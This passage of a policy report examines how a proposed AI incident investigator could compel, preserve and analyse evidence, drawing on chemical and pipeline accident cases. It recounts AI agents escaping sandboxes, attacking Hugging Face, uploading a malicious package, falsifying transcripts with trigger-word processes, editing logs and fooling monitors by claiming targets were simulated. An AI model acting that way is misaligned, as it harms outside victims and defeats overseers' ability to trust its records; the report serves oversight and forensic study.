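Transocean's argument persuaded one of the three judges, but settling the dispute took years. The government went to court in 2011, and Rosenthal (2013) ordered the company to comply in March 2013 (*U.S. v. Transocean Deepwater Drilling Inc*). That July, the Fifth Circuit refused to suspend the order during the appeal (*United States v. Transocean Deepwater Drilling, Incorporated*, 2013). By then Transocean had resisted the subpoenas for nearly three years, according to ISHN's *Transocean ordered to turn over subpoenaed documents to CSB*.

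### Exxon Mobil and the acid that did not escape

On February 18, 2015, an explosion at Exxon Mobil's refinery in Torrance, California, injured four workers and threw a 40-ton piece of debris about 100 feet into a neighboring unit. The debris landed within five feet of a tank of modified hydrofluoric acid, which is highly corrosive and toxic. The tank held thousands of gallons, according to the US Chemical Safety Board's *Statement from CSB Interim Executive Authority*, but none escaped.

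The CSB issued seven subpoenas containing 380 requests. Exxon complied with 324 of them, producing 65 witnesses and nearly 137,000 pages of documents, and refused the other 56. In the US District Court for the Central District of California's *U.S. v. Exxon Mobil Oil Corp* (2017), the judge enforced 29 of the disputed requests, rejected 26 and enforced one in part. The judge found that some had too weak a connection to the explosion. The board accepted most of this and appealed only over parts of five requests, which asked for:

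- risk assessments of the neighboring unit over the previous 15 years;
- the suppliers of the acid and the quantities Exxon bought;
- studies of the acid, including how well the modification suppressed its vapor;
- the volume and concentration of the acid in the unit's two tanks on the day of the explosion;
- documents about the hazards of the unit's location.

Exxon argued that these requests concerned a possible future accident, since no acid had been released in this one. The Ninth Circuit disagreed because Congress had told the board to investigate the "facts, conditions, and circumstances" of a release as well as its cause, and the circumstances included two tanks of toxic acid close to where the debris landed. The court also accepted the 15-year period because of the age of the refinery and its equipment.

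By the CSB's account, which MyNewsLA reported, the litigation had stalled a critical part of its investigation.

| | Transocean | Exxon Mobil |
|---|---|---|
| Accident | April 2010 | February 2015 |
| Government goes to court | 2011 | 2017 |
| First ruling | March 2013 | November 2017 |
| Appeal ruling | September 2014 | December 2019 |
| Time from accident to appeal ruling | 4 years, 5 months | 4 years, 10 months |

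The Exxon ruling would help someone investigating the attack on Hugging Face obtain OpenAI's records from May and June. Under that ruling, 15 years of risk assessments can be relevant to a single explosion, so two months of warnings are surely relevant to a cyberattack.

But the court noted in a footnote that the CSB can study potential releases but has no subpoena power for those studies. It could demand records about the acid only because something else had escaped. If an AI law copied this wording, an investigator might have no power to demand evidence about an agent that almost escaped.

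### Entering, seizing and testing

Investigators may need physical evidence as well as documents. US federal law allows National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigators who show their credentials and a written notice to enter property where an accident has happened or wreckage is located, and to do anything necessary to investigate there. They can also inspect related records and facilities during reasonable hours. They can take custody of wreckage and can test vehicles or pieces of pipeline, but they must preserve the evidence as far as feasible and avoid interfering unnecessarily with the company's services.

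These powers let the NTSB start work without waiting for a company to find and copy its files. The NTSB still has to go to court if a company disobeys an inspection notice, but locking investigators out of an accident site will attract much more attention than objecting to one of many document requests.

Aviation rules also require an aircraft's operator to keep the wreckage, the flight recorders and all related records unaltered until the NTSB takes or releases them. This preservation duty applies even before the NTSB asks for anything.

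For AI, the equivalent of entering an accident site would be having a read-only account on the developer's systems with access to the relevant logs. The equivalent of taking custody would be making a verified copy. Testing would mean running the model, and on this point European law goes further than anything the CSB or NTSB needed.

### What the European Commission can demand

Under Article 91 of the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can request documents and information from companies that provide general-purpose AI models. Article 92 lets it evaluate a model, and Article 93 lets it require a company to reduce a model's risks or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. If a company withholds access, gives misleading answers or breaks the Act's other rules, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its yearly worldwide sales or €15 million, whichever is higher.

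*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets the European Commission demand a model's weights, its source code and access to the computers that host it. The Commission can also ask to inspect and change the system's state while using it, and to have every level of access that the company's employees have. It can make the company turn off logging that would reveal what the evaluators are doing. An AI incident investigator should have all these powers, but should keep its own record of each test in case the company disputes the results.

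The Commission is a regulator, however. It evaluates models to check compliance or study serious risks, not to explain accidents to the public.

The European Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, 2026, three weeks after its enforcement powers took effect, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. OpenAI and Anthropic had already supplied documents voluntarily, but the office considered them insufficient and sent both companies requests about their incidents, according to Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026).

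Bloomberg reported on December 4 that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open that month or in January. The Commission had not announced either investigation by December 6. A spokesperson said it had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

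### The research exemption

The Commission may not have authority over these incidents. The Act covers any company that places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the provider is based. But its definition of such a model excludes those used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market, as Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026) points out. OpenAI never intended to release the research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack.

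Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, argues that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply" to development and testing, and that its drafters never anticipated agents escaping from tests. An unnamed Commission official replied that the Act becomes enforceable once a model escapes and affects the EU market, which the official said had happened with Hugging Face. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) relays both arguments from a Euronews report.

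Scannell's reading fits the text better, at least for the research model. The exemption is harder to apply to GPT-5.6 Sol, which ran the remaining agents, because it was already publicly available. According to Bloomberg's sources, the Commission might also argue that the companies failed to properly assess the risks of their internal research. Even if the Commission wins, its theory depends on where an agent ends up, so it would not cover an agent that took over a developer's internal network but never affected anyone in Europe.

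Transocean's lawyers exploited a similar weakness. The CSB had to apply the term "stationary source", which Congress had written with industrial plants in mind, to a floating rig. European legislators wrote about models on the market, but the first major test of their law involves a model that was never for sale.

In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has been able to start more easily because it already had broad powers to protect consumers. On October 14 it sent OpenAI and Anthropic civil investigative demands, a type of subpoena, each more than 50 pages long. It asked for documents about security incidents and safeguards, along with marketing materials and privacy policies, and planned to make executives testify, according to Curi (2026), in *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*. These demands may produce very useful evidence. But the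 FTC is looking for unfair or deceptive conduct that it could take to court, so if the company misled nobody, the FTC has no particular reason to work out why an agent behaved as it did.

### Authority over tests and near misses

An American law for the proposed investigator should cover any AI system that a frontier developer trains, tests or uses, even if the developer hasn't released it. The law should avoid words such as "deployed" or "placed on the market" when defining the investigator's authority. Illinois's AI safety law already covers development, according to Huxiu, although its main disclosure duties depend on deployment.

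The law also needs to cover companies that deny an incident occurred. Transocean and Exxon both accepted that a release had occurred, and disputed what followed from it. An AI developer could argue that the investigator has no authority until it proves a containment failure happened, and the investigator might need the developer's logs to prove that. The law should allow subpoenas to find out whether an incident occurred, including during the preliminary inquiry.

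Congress should name near misses as a subject of investigation to avoid the gap in the CSB's law. It could authorize the investigator to examine the facts, circumstances and causes of a containment failure, the harm it could have done, and any serious attempt that came close to succeeding. That would cover an agent that got past every barrier except the last, but would not justify a subpoena every time an agent tried a forbidden command and received an error message.

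### Keeping the evidence

A subpoena is useless if the evidence no longer exists. The preservation duty should begin automatically at the same moment as the 72-hour period for reporting an escape. If the company denies the incident, the duty should begin when it receives a preservation order. It should cover:

- the weights of every model involved, and relevant checkpoints, which are copies saved during training;
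- transcripts from the incident and from earlier runs in the same sandbox;
- network, account and monitoring logs;
- the sandbox's settings and software, and the storage of any shared system the agents used;
- alerts and staff messages about the incident.

The company should make a copy before it repairs or replaces anything. It could still shut down a dangerous model, as OpenAI did with its research model, provided it kept the weights and the means to decrypt them.

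Storing the weights would be cheap for these companies. A model with a trillion weights, at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes, which fits on an ordinary hard drive. Full checkpoints can be several times larger because they also contain data needed to resume training, but keeping a few would still be affordable. Keeping every log and transcript indefinitely would be a much greater burden and could threaten users' privacy. The duty to preserve material should cover only the systems and period connected with the incident, and should lapse after perhaps 90 days unless the investigator extends it.

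### Faster courts and daily penalties

A company should have about a week to object to a subpoena, and in the meantime it should have to hand over everything it does not dispute. The investigator should be able to go to court with its own lawyers. The Justice Department represented the Chemical Safety Board in both the Transocean and Exxon cases, and that arrangement could cause delays or conflicts if the department were also considering a prosecution.

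Congress should ask judges to give these cases priority and aim to rule within 30 days, though it cannot guarantee that a difficult case will finish on time. More important, an appeal should not suspend the order unless the appeals court finds a strong reason to suspend it. A company may suffer a loss if it hands over a secret and then wins its appeal, so the investigator could hold the most sensitive material under seal until the appeal ends.

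Once a court has ordered a company to comply, the company should pay a penalty for each day of delay. Judges can already fine companies for contempt, but a penalty fixed in advance would leave less to argue about. The amount should depend on the company's revenue, because a flat fine that would deter a startup might not deter a large developer. EU competition law, for example, lets the Commission penalize a company up to 5% of its average daily turnover for each day it fails to supply information that the Commission has formally ordered.

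The court would impose these penalties for withholding evidence, regardless of who caused the incident, so they would not turn the investigator into a regulator. A company that objects promptly and in good faith should pay nothing while the judge considers its objection. Otherwise it might drop a valid objection because it could not risk losing.

### Cloud companies and foreign affiliates

The investigator should be able to subpoena cloud companies, contractors, outside evaluators and victims as well as the developer. The Stored Communications Act, a federal privacy law, restricts which customer files cloud companies can give the government without a warrant, so Congress would have to write a narrow exception or make developers consent to disclosure by their cloud providers.

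American courts can already order a company to produce records under its control, even if they are stored abroad. The AI law should make clear that these records include those held by affiliates the developer can direct. It should also cover foreign developers that offer models in the United States, much as the EU's AI Act covers American companies that sell in Europe. Even then, foreign privacy law might forbid a transfer, and a developer with no American staff, property or customers could ignore the subpoena.

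The company's internal investigation is also likely to cause disputes, because the company may ask its lawyers to run it and then claim that the results are confidential legal advice. The law should let genuine legal advice stay confidential but require the company to hand over the underlying logs, test results and technical findings.

### Searches without a warrant

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution protects companies as well as people from unreasonable searches. A subpoena usually satisfies it because the company can challenge the demand before handing anything over. In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down a local law that made hotels show their guest registers to police on demand, because it gave hotels no such opportunity.

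Entering a building or searching a computer system is more intrusive. In *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978), the Court ruled that workplace safety inspectors generally need a warrant if the owner refuses to admit them, although they do not need evidence of a crime to get one. The Court has made exceptions for a few closely regulated industries, such as firearms dealing and mining. An AI investigator should not count on a similar exception, since frontier AI has had little regulation.

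The investigator should use subpoenas for most evidence, and enter premises or systems only with the company's consent or a warrant. If it has reason to think someone is about to destroy evidence, it should be able to ask a judge for a same-day order. This would be slower than an unrestricted right of entry, but much less likely to fail in court.

### Burden and duplicate inquiries

Companies will object, sometimes rightly, that these demands take engineers away from urgent repairs. The Exxon judge rejected almost half of the disputed requests, and the CSB did not appeal most of those rejections, which suggests that some of the requests were hard to defend.

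Digital evidence can be searched, so an investigator need not demand every transcript. It could give the company a search to run, check a random sample of the transcripts the search didn't return, and ask for more if necessary. A simple search of this kind eventually gave METR's team most of the transcripts it needed from OpenAI. The investigator should also pay for any substantial computing time its tests use, so that it has a reason to limit them.

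Duplication is the more serious complaint because so many agencies are already involved. OpenAI and Anthropic face the FTC's demands as well as the Commission's questions. The FTC's investigation also includes METR (Capelouto and Gold, 2026, *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR*), so even the outside investigators may have to answer an agency's questions. After the Exxon ruling, the trade magazine Chemical Engineering reported that overlapping administrative, civil and criminal cases had also become more common after industrial accidents.

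Congress could reduce the work by having the agencies agree on one preservation notice and one index of the evidence. The company could then prepare logs and transcripts once, in a shared format, and each agency would request what it had the authority to see. The proposed investigator should have priority in testing the models and systems involved, as the NTSB does with wreckage. But it should not become a way for prosecutors to obtain evidence they could not lawfully demand themselves, because companies would then have good reason to fight every subpoena it issued.

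## How would investigators examine model weights, logs and training records?

Once a developer complies with a subpoena, investigators have to work out what the evidence proves. A network log may show that an agent connected to Hugging Face at a certain minute, but not why. The weights produced the behavior, but nobody can find the reason for it just by reading them. Investigators therefore need several kinds of evidence and ways to check them against one another.

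### What each item can prove

| Evidence | What it can help prove | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | How the model behaves when investigators run it again | Nobody can read a motive directly from the numbers |
| Training checkpoints | When in training a behavior first appeared | Developers may have kept only a few |
| Transcripts | What an agent read, wrote as reasoning and did | The agent may have falsified parts, and its reasoning can mislead |
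| Infrastructure and network logs | Which machines ran what, and where data went | They seldom explain the purpose |
| Instructions | Whether the task permitted or encouraged the behavior | Agents may also follow requests from elsewhere |
| Safeguard settings | Which protections were on | They don't show whether a protection would have worked |
| Training data | Whether the model had met similar situations before | Finding an example doesn't prove that it had any effect |
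| Reward records | Whether training favored the behavior | Many rewards may have acted together |

Reward records come from reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks, a scoring system rates the attempts, and the developer adjusts the weights to make high-scoring behavior more likely. If the model scored well when it cheated, training may have taught it to cheat.

Investigators can read an agent's instructions quickly, and these can settle a dispute. OpenAI's agents were instructed to attack each program through one particular flaw and warned that other methods would fail, so unclear wording is a poor explanation for their cheating. But agents on the message board also received requests from one another and may have treated them as instructions. One OpenAI researcher told METR that the agents had learned in training to collaborate with other agents in certain cases, which could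 explain why they complied. METR could not investigate this because its agreement excluded training. An investigator with the reward records could check which kinds of collaboration had scored well.

OpenAI had also deliberately switched off its filters against cyberattacks for these tests. METR thought the filters would probably have blocked many of the agents' actions, but checking this was also outside its terms. Investigators should be able to check fairly easily by running the filters over the transcripts and seeing what they flag. Anthropic tested its safeguards against three of its incidents and found that one set of filters would have blocked all three and another would have blocked two.

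Ezell and colleagues recommend separate logs for each part of an AI system, so that investigators can distinguish the model's contribution from that of the surrounding software. They also want developers to record how an agent gained access to each tool, including whose credentials it used.

Training records help investigators judge how far to trust a transcript. Ezell and colleagues cite research in which penalizing a model for reasoning about cheating led it to hide its cheating. Before relying on an agent's chain of thought, an investigator should find out whether the developer ever scored the agent's reasoning during training. According to METR, OpenAI tries to avoid scoring chains of thought.

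### Three levels of access

*AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) classifies investigations by what the investigator can reach. With black-box access, an investigator sees only a system's inputs, outputs and outward behavior. Grey-box access adds logs, instructions and records of an agent's actions. White-box access adds the weights, checkpoints and training data.

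Dehghantanha and Homayoun illustrate the difference between levels of access with an invented case in which a financial firm's AI assistant starts steering clients toward a fraudulent product. A regulator with black-box access can show that the assistant does this repeatedly, but cannot tell whether the fault lies in the model or in what it was reading. The firm, which has grey-box access, can show from its logs that a suspicious document was not enough to cause the behavior. The company that made the model can link the behavior to corrupted training examples. They acknowledge that nobody has yet evaluated their framework across real investigations, but it fits the five kinds of dispute about AI incidents well.

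| Dispute | Black box: inputs and outputs | Grey box: logs and transcripts | White box: weights and training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did it happen? | Only if an outsider has a trace of it | Usually, if the logs are complete | Little to add |
| Which system did it? | Seldom | Usually, if the logs record the model version | Can check that a preserved model matches the transcripts |
| How far did it spread? | Only on systems that outsiders control | As far as the logs extend | Little to add |
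| What caused it? | Educated guesses | Faults in the task, permissions or sandbox | Tests of whether training contributed |
| Has the developer fixed it? | Whether one known trick still works | Whether the sandbox and permissions have changed | Whether the new model behaves differently in the same situation |

An investigator can therefore begin with the logs and transcripts, and examine the weights only if the cause or the remedy is in dispute. That would be less intrusive for developers. It would also avoid wasted effort, because examining the weights can't show whether an agent reached the internet on a particular night.

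Outsiders without legal powers often get only black-box access. Representative Greg Casar (2026) asked Anthropic in August for logs of its incidents and complained in September that the company had not released them. He also said Anthropic had not answered a question about how often its internal models had acted outside their authorized containers in the past year. METR had grey-box access at OpenAI, with excellent transcripts, but could not run the main model. Anthropic had white-box access when it studied its own models.

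### What METR says a full inquiry needs

In July 2026, METR published a list of the access that outside researchers would need to find the root cause of such an incident. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* describes the main items, which vary greatly in cost.

| Access | What it would show | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Running every model involved | Whether the behavior recurs in similar situations, and what stops it | Computing time and a secure place to run the models |
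| Rebuilding the environment | Whether the task or sandbox contributed | Engineers' time, especially if the company has replaced the original systems |
| Complete transcripts | What agents did, in what order, and whether they hid it | Analysis, for which METR used about $400,000 in computing credits at OpenAI |
| Interviews | What staff knew and decided | Staff time during urgent repairs |
| Searching training data | How often similar behavior occurred in training | Computing time to read a huge volume of records |
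| Retraining without selected data | Whether those data contributed to the behavior | Probably far more than anything else on the list |

Investigators would search training data by giving an AI model a description of the behavior and having it mark every record that fits. Anthropic did something similar after finding that Claude Mythos 5 had tended to explain away evidence that its targets were real. It found examples of this biased reasoning in reinforcement learning records, but the rate did not rise during training, which suggests that the training tasks were not directly rewarding it. Anthropic found no single root cause, but adding more training tasks aimed at good conduct reduced the problem. A developer may therefore find a remedy without fully explaining what went wrong.

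Retraining would be a more direct test. A developer could train two copies of a model from the same checkpoint, one with the suspect data and one without, and compare how they behave. It would have to repeat the experiment to rule out chance. Starting from a late checkpoint would save a lot of money but would miss anything the model had learned earlier. Using a smaller model would also be cheaper, but it might never show the behavior. Investigators should probably reserve retraining for cases where a search has already narrowed the suspect data to a small set and the result would change the remedy.

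METR acknowledges that a full inquiry could take weeks or months, and suggests that narrower inquiries could establish the basic facts sooner. At least the first item on its list is practical. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the raw chain of thought, for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. But the companies took part voluntarily, and METR let any of them withdraw without telling the public.

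### Taking custody of the evidence

Dehghantanha and Homayoun rank nine kinds of evidence by how quickly they disappear, starting with the memory of the chips that run the model, which the next request may overwrite. The exact text in the model's context and network traffic in transit disappear nearly as fast. Logs last longer, and weights and training data last longest. By the time investigators arrive, the shortest-lived evidence will be gone unless the company was already recording it. They should start with the logs and any shared storage the agents used, since the preservation duty should keep the weights safe for a few more days.

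Next, a technician copies each file and fingerprints it with a hash function, a calculation that turns a file of any size into a short string of characters. Changing even one number in the weights would almost certainly produce a different string. The investigator and the developer should both sign a list of these fingerprints and keep a copy, so that either can later prove whether a file has changed.

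A fingerprint cannot prove that the developer supplied the right file. To check, investigators can feed a recorded transcript into the preserved model and calculate how probable each word was, given everything before it. The model that produced the transcript should assign its words high probabilities, and a different model will usually assign them lower ones. This test may not distinguish between two checkpoints saved a few hours apart.

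Cryptography may eventually provide stronger proof. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) describes how a developer can commit to a particular model and then prove that a given response came from it. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, reports an overhead of 70 to 95 times, which is far too much for everything an agent writes but might be acceptable for a few disputed responses. The developer would need to commit before the incident, because afterward it could choose a different model that suited it better.

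The weights should stay on the developer's secured machines, because a second copy elsewhere would give thieves a second target. Ezell and colleagues also suggest on-site access, or a custom connection for examining a model remotely. *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access* (Abdullahi, 2026) describes a partial precedent, in which Anthropic gave METR employee-level access to internal systems for safety reviews. An incident investigator would need more separation from the company than an employee has. It should have its own servers within the developer's data center, which the developer's engineers could access only with an investigator present.

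Because the model has already broken out of one sandbox, investigators should run an isolated copy with no route to the internet or the company's other systems, and build imitations of the websites and services that the agents originally reached. They can reproduce the flawed sandbox inside a stronger one and see whether the agent escapes into the outer sandbox.

Investigators should record every query they make, including the exact model, the settings and the full response, even when a test produces nothing interesting. If they run a model 200 times and publish only the three worst responses, readers will get a misleading idea of how it usually behaves.

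### Comparing logs with outside records

OpenAI's agents developed their method of falsifying transcripts over several days. At first, an agent started a background process that waited for a command containing a chosen trigger word and then inserted false text before the real output. By July 11, agents could also hide the real output, and a few hours later they could substitute a different command. In one test, an agent appeared to tell the computer to print "REAL" and then pause. The computer skipped the pause, and the transcript recorded the output as "SPOOFTEST".

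A missing pause is a useful clue, but only if the transcript records precise times. METR's transcripts did not record the times of individual actions. The team found moments when an agent had learned the time, for example by asking the computer for the date, and estimated the times in between. In a check against about 139,000 known times, half the estimates were within roughly 12 seconds, though one was about nine hours off. The estimates were usually good enough to put events in order, but they would not reliably reveal a missing pause of a few seconds. Developers should record the exact time of each action on a machine that agents cannot reach.

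Keeping records on separate systems helped in other ways. Some agents edited the logs they could find in their own containers (the closed-off environments they ran in), but METR's transcripts came from a different logging system, so the edits did not affect them. Sometimes a container reset itself to an earlier state, which erased the latest part of both the transcript and the agent's memory. METR estimated that resets had removed 3 to 4% of the agents' activity after they found the message board. The messages survived, and one agent found some that it had written but did not remember sending.

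Investigators can extend this method to records outside the company. According to The Decoder, Hugging Face counted roughly 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days. Investigators could randomly sample those actions and look for each one's network connection in OpenAI's logs and its command in a transcript. If they found a connection but no command, the transcript might be incomplete or false. If they found neither, the action might have come from an agent nobody had identified, or from an unrelated attacker.

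Investigators would also need records from Modal Labs. The agents sent some of their requests to Hugging Face through a sandbox that one of Modal's customers had rented, so OpenAI's network logs might show only a connection to Modal. Records from Modal or its customer could show that the requests went on to Hugging Face. To conceal an attack, a developer would have to make its logs agree with those of two companies it did not control.

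### Why the weights do not reveal a motive

Suppose a developer says its agent attacked a real company because the agent believed the company was part of a simulation. Investigators who have the weights can run the model and study its activations, the intermediate numbers it computes to produce each word. Some patterns in these numbers correspond to recognizable ideas, but researchers cannot yet reliably use them to determine what a model believed or intended.

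Anthropic faced this question with Mythos 5, which had uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public library of software. Fifteen systems installed the package, and the model used credentials that one of them leaked to enter a security company's database. Throughout, it wrote in its chain of thought that it was in a simulation.

Anthropic tested that claim in several ways. It showed separate copies of Mythos 5 each result from the incident without the preceding context, and they were much more likely to interpret the results as signs of a real system. When questioned about the incident, the model gave inconsistent answers and was more willing to admit possible harm if told that no outside observer would see its reply. Its activations provided weak evidence that some of its statements were more confident than its internal state, or inconsistent with it.

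Together, these results are good evidence that the model's reasoning was biased toward continuing the task. But even with the weights, the training records and the people who built the model, Anthropic could not say exactly what the model had believed. Dehghantanha and Homayoun sensibly advise investigators to treat evidence from inside a model as an indicator of cause, not as proof.

Investigators can often find a remedy without determining a model's motive. Claude Opus 4.7, another of the models involved, identified its target as a real company but treated the attack as allowed by the exercise. When Anthropic reran parts of the incident with clues that nobody had authorized the attack, the model went ahead much less often. This suggests that clearer limits on the task would help, whatever the model's motive.

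### Why a rerun may turn out differently

A model usually chooses each word partly at random, and a different choice early on can make a long run turn out very differently. Investigators can save the random seed, the number the computer uses to generate these choices, but small differences in hardware or software can still change the result. The agent's surroundings can also affect the result, since a website may have changed after the incident or a password may no longer work.

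Reruns are even harder when agents work together. Investigators could give one of the Hugging Face attackers the same messages it received in July, but as soon as it did something different, the other agents' recorded replies would no longer make sense. Investigators would have to rerun the whole group, which would be much more expensive and even less predictable.

The best method is to rerun the model many times from the same point and report how often each outcome occurs. In one of Anthropic's incidents, an internal research model stopped its attack as soon as it identified the target as real. But when Anthropic reran it from earlier points, the model usually kept attacking, so Anthropic concluded that the good outcome might have been luck.

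Rates also help investigators judge a remedy. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. The newer models did so only after writing that they were in a simulation, which was true this time, so Anthropic is cautious about what the result implies for real systems. A developer that claims to have fixed a model should have to publish both its failure rate and the test conditions.

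### Why investigators need AI analysts

The transcripts in an investigation could take one person decades to read. If investigators received 1,300 transcripts of 2 million tokens each, they would have 1.95 billion words to read, at 0.75 words per token. Someone reading 250 words a minute would need about 130,000 hours, or 65 years of full-time work. METR had roughly this number of transcripts, and many were longer than 2 million tokens.

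AI can read them much faster. By METR's last visit, OpenAI was letting its AI analysts process up to 400 million tokens a minute. At that speed, they could in theory read the illustrative collection once in under seven minutes.

METR checked for missing transcripts by picking messages at random and trying to trace each one to an agent whose transcript it had. If investigators can trace all 100 messages in such a sample, they can be 95% confident that fewer than about 3% of all the messages came from unknown agents. If the true share were 3%, the chance that the sample would contain no such messages would be 0.97^100, or just under 5%. METR failed to trace one message in its sample of 100, which raises the limit to about 4.7%.

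This calculation applies only to messages in the collection that investigators sampled. It also assumes that the tracing of each message was correct, and at OpenAI an AI agent did the tracing.

### Checking the AI analysts

METR's AI analysts sometimes accepted an agent's excuses, and Anthropic found the same weakness in one type of monitor. That type of monitor would not have flagged the Mythos 5 incident because it accepted the model's reasoning that the targets were simulated. Investigators should therefore have one analyst read the full transcript and another read only the actions and their results. If the second analyst sees an attack where the first sees a harmless exercise, a person should read that part of the transcript.

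Simple searches are useful because they flag every match, whatever arguments a transcript contains. In its wider search for incidents, Anthropic first scanned every transcript for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, then had Claude review the 9.2 million (about 2%) that the scan flagged. This method can still miss an agent that reached the internet without leaving one of the expected signs, so investigators should also sample the transcripts that were not flagged.

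Investigators should use models from more than one developer to read the transcripts, especially if the developer's own model took part in the incident. Sending the transcripts to a competitor would expose the developer's secrets, but investigators could install an open-weight model, which anyone can download, on the secured machines. A different model may still make some of the same mistakes. It may also refuse to help, since the transcripts are full of hacking. METR had this problem with GPT-5.6 Sol until OpenAI turned off the model's cybersecurity filters.

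Investigators could estimate how much their analysts miss by planting test items. METR found clear evidence of falsified commands in 96 transcripts, but knew it had missed some cases, including one by the agent that started the main message board. Suppose investigators add 50 falsified commands to copies of other transcripts, and the analyst finds 40 of them. If the real ones are equally hard to spot, the analyst is missing about a fifth, and the true number of affected transcripts is closer to 120. Agents may hide real tampering better than investigators hide their test items, so 120 would probably be an underestimate. Investigators should label the altered copies to keep them out of the evidence.

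People also need to check samples of what the analysts flagged and what they ignored. When METR searched for agents that had considered alerting a human, the analyst returned ten cases, at least four of them false alarms. People could examine all ten, but for larger searches they should check a random selection, because an analyst asked for its best examples will leave out the doubtful ones.

Even accurate counts can differ if the search criteria differ. METR's final search found that at least 20% of the agents had shown clear interest in tampering with their transcripts, while earlier searches with looser criteria put the figure at around 50%. Investigators should publish the instructions they gave their analysts alongside the numbers, so that a developer and its critics don't argue over two figures that measure different things.

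## How would investigators get truthful accounts from staff?

OpenAI's records show that its on-call staff let the test continue after the June 27 alarm, but may not show why. The staff may have believed the sandbox would hold, or feared delaying the work. An investigator would have to ask them, but the agreement for METR's nine interviews did not cover this subject.

The CSB's policy on worker participation describes workers as "often critical sources of information," according to EHS Daily Advisor's *CSB Investigations* (2018). But workers who fear prosecution or losing their jobs may refuse to talk, as several did after a fatal pipeline rupture in Bellingham, Washington.

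### The Bellingham rupture

On June 10, 1999, a pipeline belonging to the Olympic Pipe Line Company burst and released about 237,000 gallons of gasoline into a creek that ran through a city park. The gasoline caught fire about an hour and a half later and burned along a mile and a half of the creek. Two 10-year-old boys and an 18-year-old man died.

The NTSB's *Pipeline Rupture and Subsequent Fire in Bellingham, Washington, June 10, 1999* (2002) traces the rupture to several failures. A construction crew had gouged the pipe in 1994, and Olympic had misjudged inspection results that suggested damage. On the day of the accident, the control room's computer stopped responding, probably because an employee was adding records to its database while it was running the pipeline. Pressure built up, a valve closed automatically, and the weakened pipe burst. About 40 minutes later, the controller restarted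 the pipeline with his supervisor's approval, sending more gasoline into the creek.

Neither man would discuss the accident with the NTSB, because the Justice Department had opened a criminal investigation. The engineering manager also refused to answer questions. He had been at a new terminal on the pipeline when workers tried to correct a relief valve that the manufacturer had set up wrongly. The NTSB could reconstruct many of the controller's actions from the computer log, but could not find out whether he had checked the pressure readings before restarting the pipeline. It could only suppose that he thought the line was partly empty.

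The computer's log also had no record of who had done what, because all the operators used the same login. OpenAI's package library had the same weakness.

The employees who did talk were very helpful. The man who had been working on the database explained what he had added and when the errors began. Other controllers described their frustration with the new terminal, where a valve had shut off the flow 41 times in six months. They had complained to supervisors and engineers, but Olympic had not treated the closures as abnormal, and management gave the controllers no extra guidance. Investigators could have learned about the closures from the valve's records alone, but not about the complaints.

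The criminal investigation also delayed work on the physical evidence. The NTSB's chairman complained that his investigators could not do destructive tests on the pipe (Oil & Gas Journal, *Investigations continue on Olympic pipeline gasoline spill*). Its managing director, Dan Campbell, testified that more than a year after the accident, the NTSB still had not spoken to most of the key people who had been operating the pipeline (House Subcommittee on Aviation, *The Trend Toward Criminalizing Aviation Accidents*, 2000).

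The Olympic employees' fear of prosecution was evidently realistic. Olympic was indicted in September 2001, according to *Company Indicted for 1999 Washington State Pipeline Rupture* (2001). The NTSB adopted its report in October 2002, more than three years after the accident. In June 2003, a court sentenced three former Olympic employees and ordered two companies to pay $51 million in criminal and civil penalties, according to the EPA's *Two Companies; Three Former Employees Sentenced in Fatal Washington State Gasoline Pipeline* (2003).

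The NTSB still determined the probable cause, because it got most of the evidence it needed from the pipe, the valves and the other witnesses. It would have had much more trouble if the main question had been why the controller and his supervisor made their decision. In the OpenAI case, why people made the decisions they did is one of the most important open questions.

### The right to stay silent

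The Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution lets people refuse to give testimony that could help convict them of a crime. They can invoke it before a safety investigator as well as in court, and a subpoena does not override it. But the risk of prosecution must be real, so an engineer cannot refuse to answer merely because the truth would be embarrassing.

Companies do not have this right. In *Hale v. Henkel* (1906), the Supreme Court treated it as a personal protection and reasoned that a corporation must let the state examine its records because it exists only with the state's permission. In *Braswell v. United States* (1988), the Court added that an employee who keeps a company's records must produce them even if they incriminate that employee. OpenAI would therefore have to hand over its staff's work messages about the June alarm, but staff who reasonably feared prosecution could decline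 to explain what they meant.

The government can overcome a refusal to testify by granting use immunity. Prosecutors then cannot use the testimony, or any evidence it leads them to, against the witness, but they can still prosecute with evidence they obtained independently. A promise of confidentiality does not have the same legal effect, so a frightened witness could accept the promise and still stay silent.

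### Lawyers in the interview room

At the same hearing, Marshall Filler, a lawyer for aircraft repair companies, said he expected that if prosecutions became common, a company would respond to an accident by hiring criminal lawyers and offering to pay for lawyers for its employees. The employees' lawyers would tell them not to talk, because silence would be in their interest.

This advice may be sound for the employee. The arrangement is more troubling when one lawyer represents both the employee and the company. An engineer who wants to tell investigators that a manager ignored a warning would have to do so in front of the manager's lawyer.

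The CSB and the NTSB have different rules for getting truthful accounts from staff. The CSB's rules are in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Administrative Investigations*, and the NTSB's are in the Code of Federal Regulations (2021).

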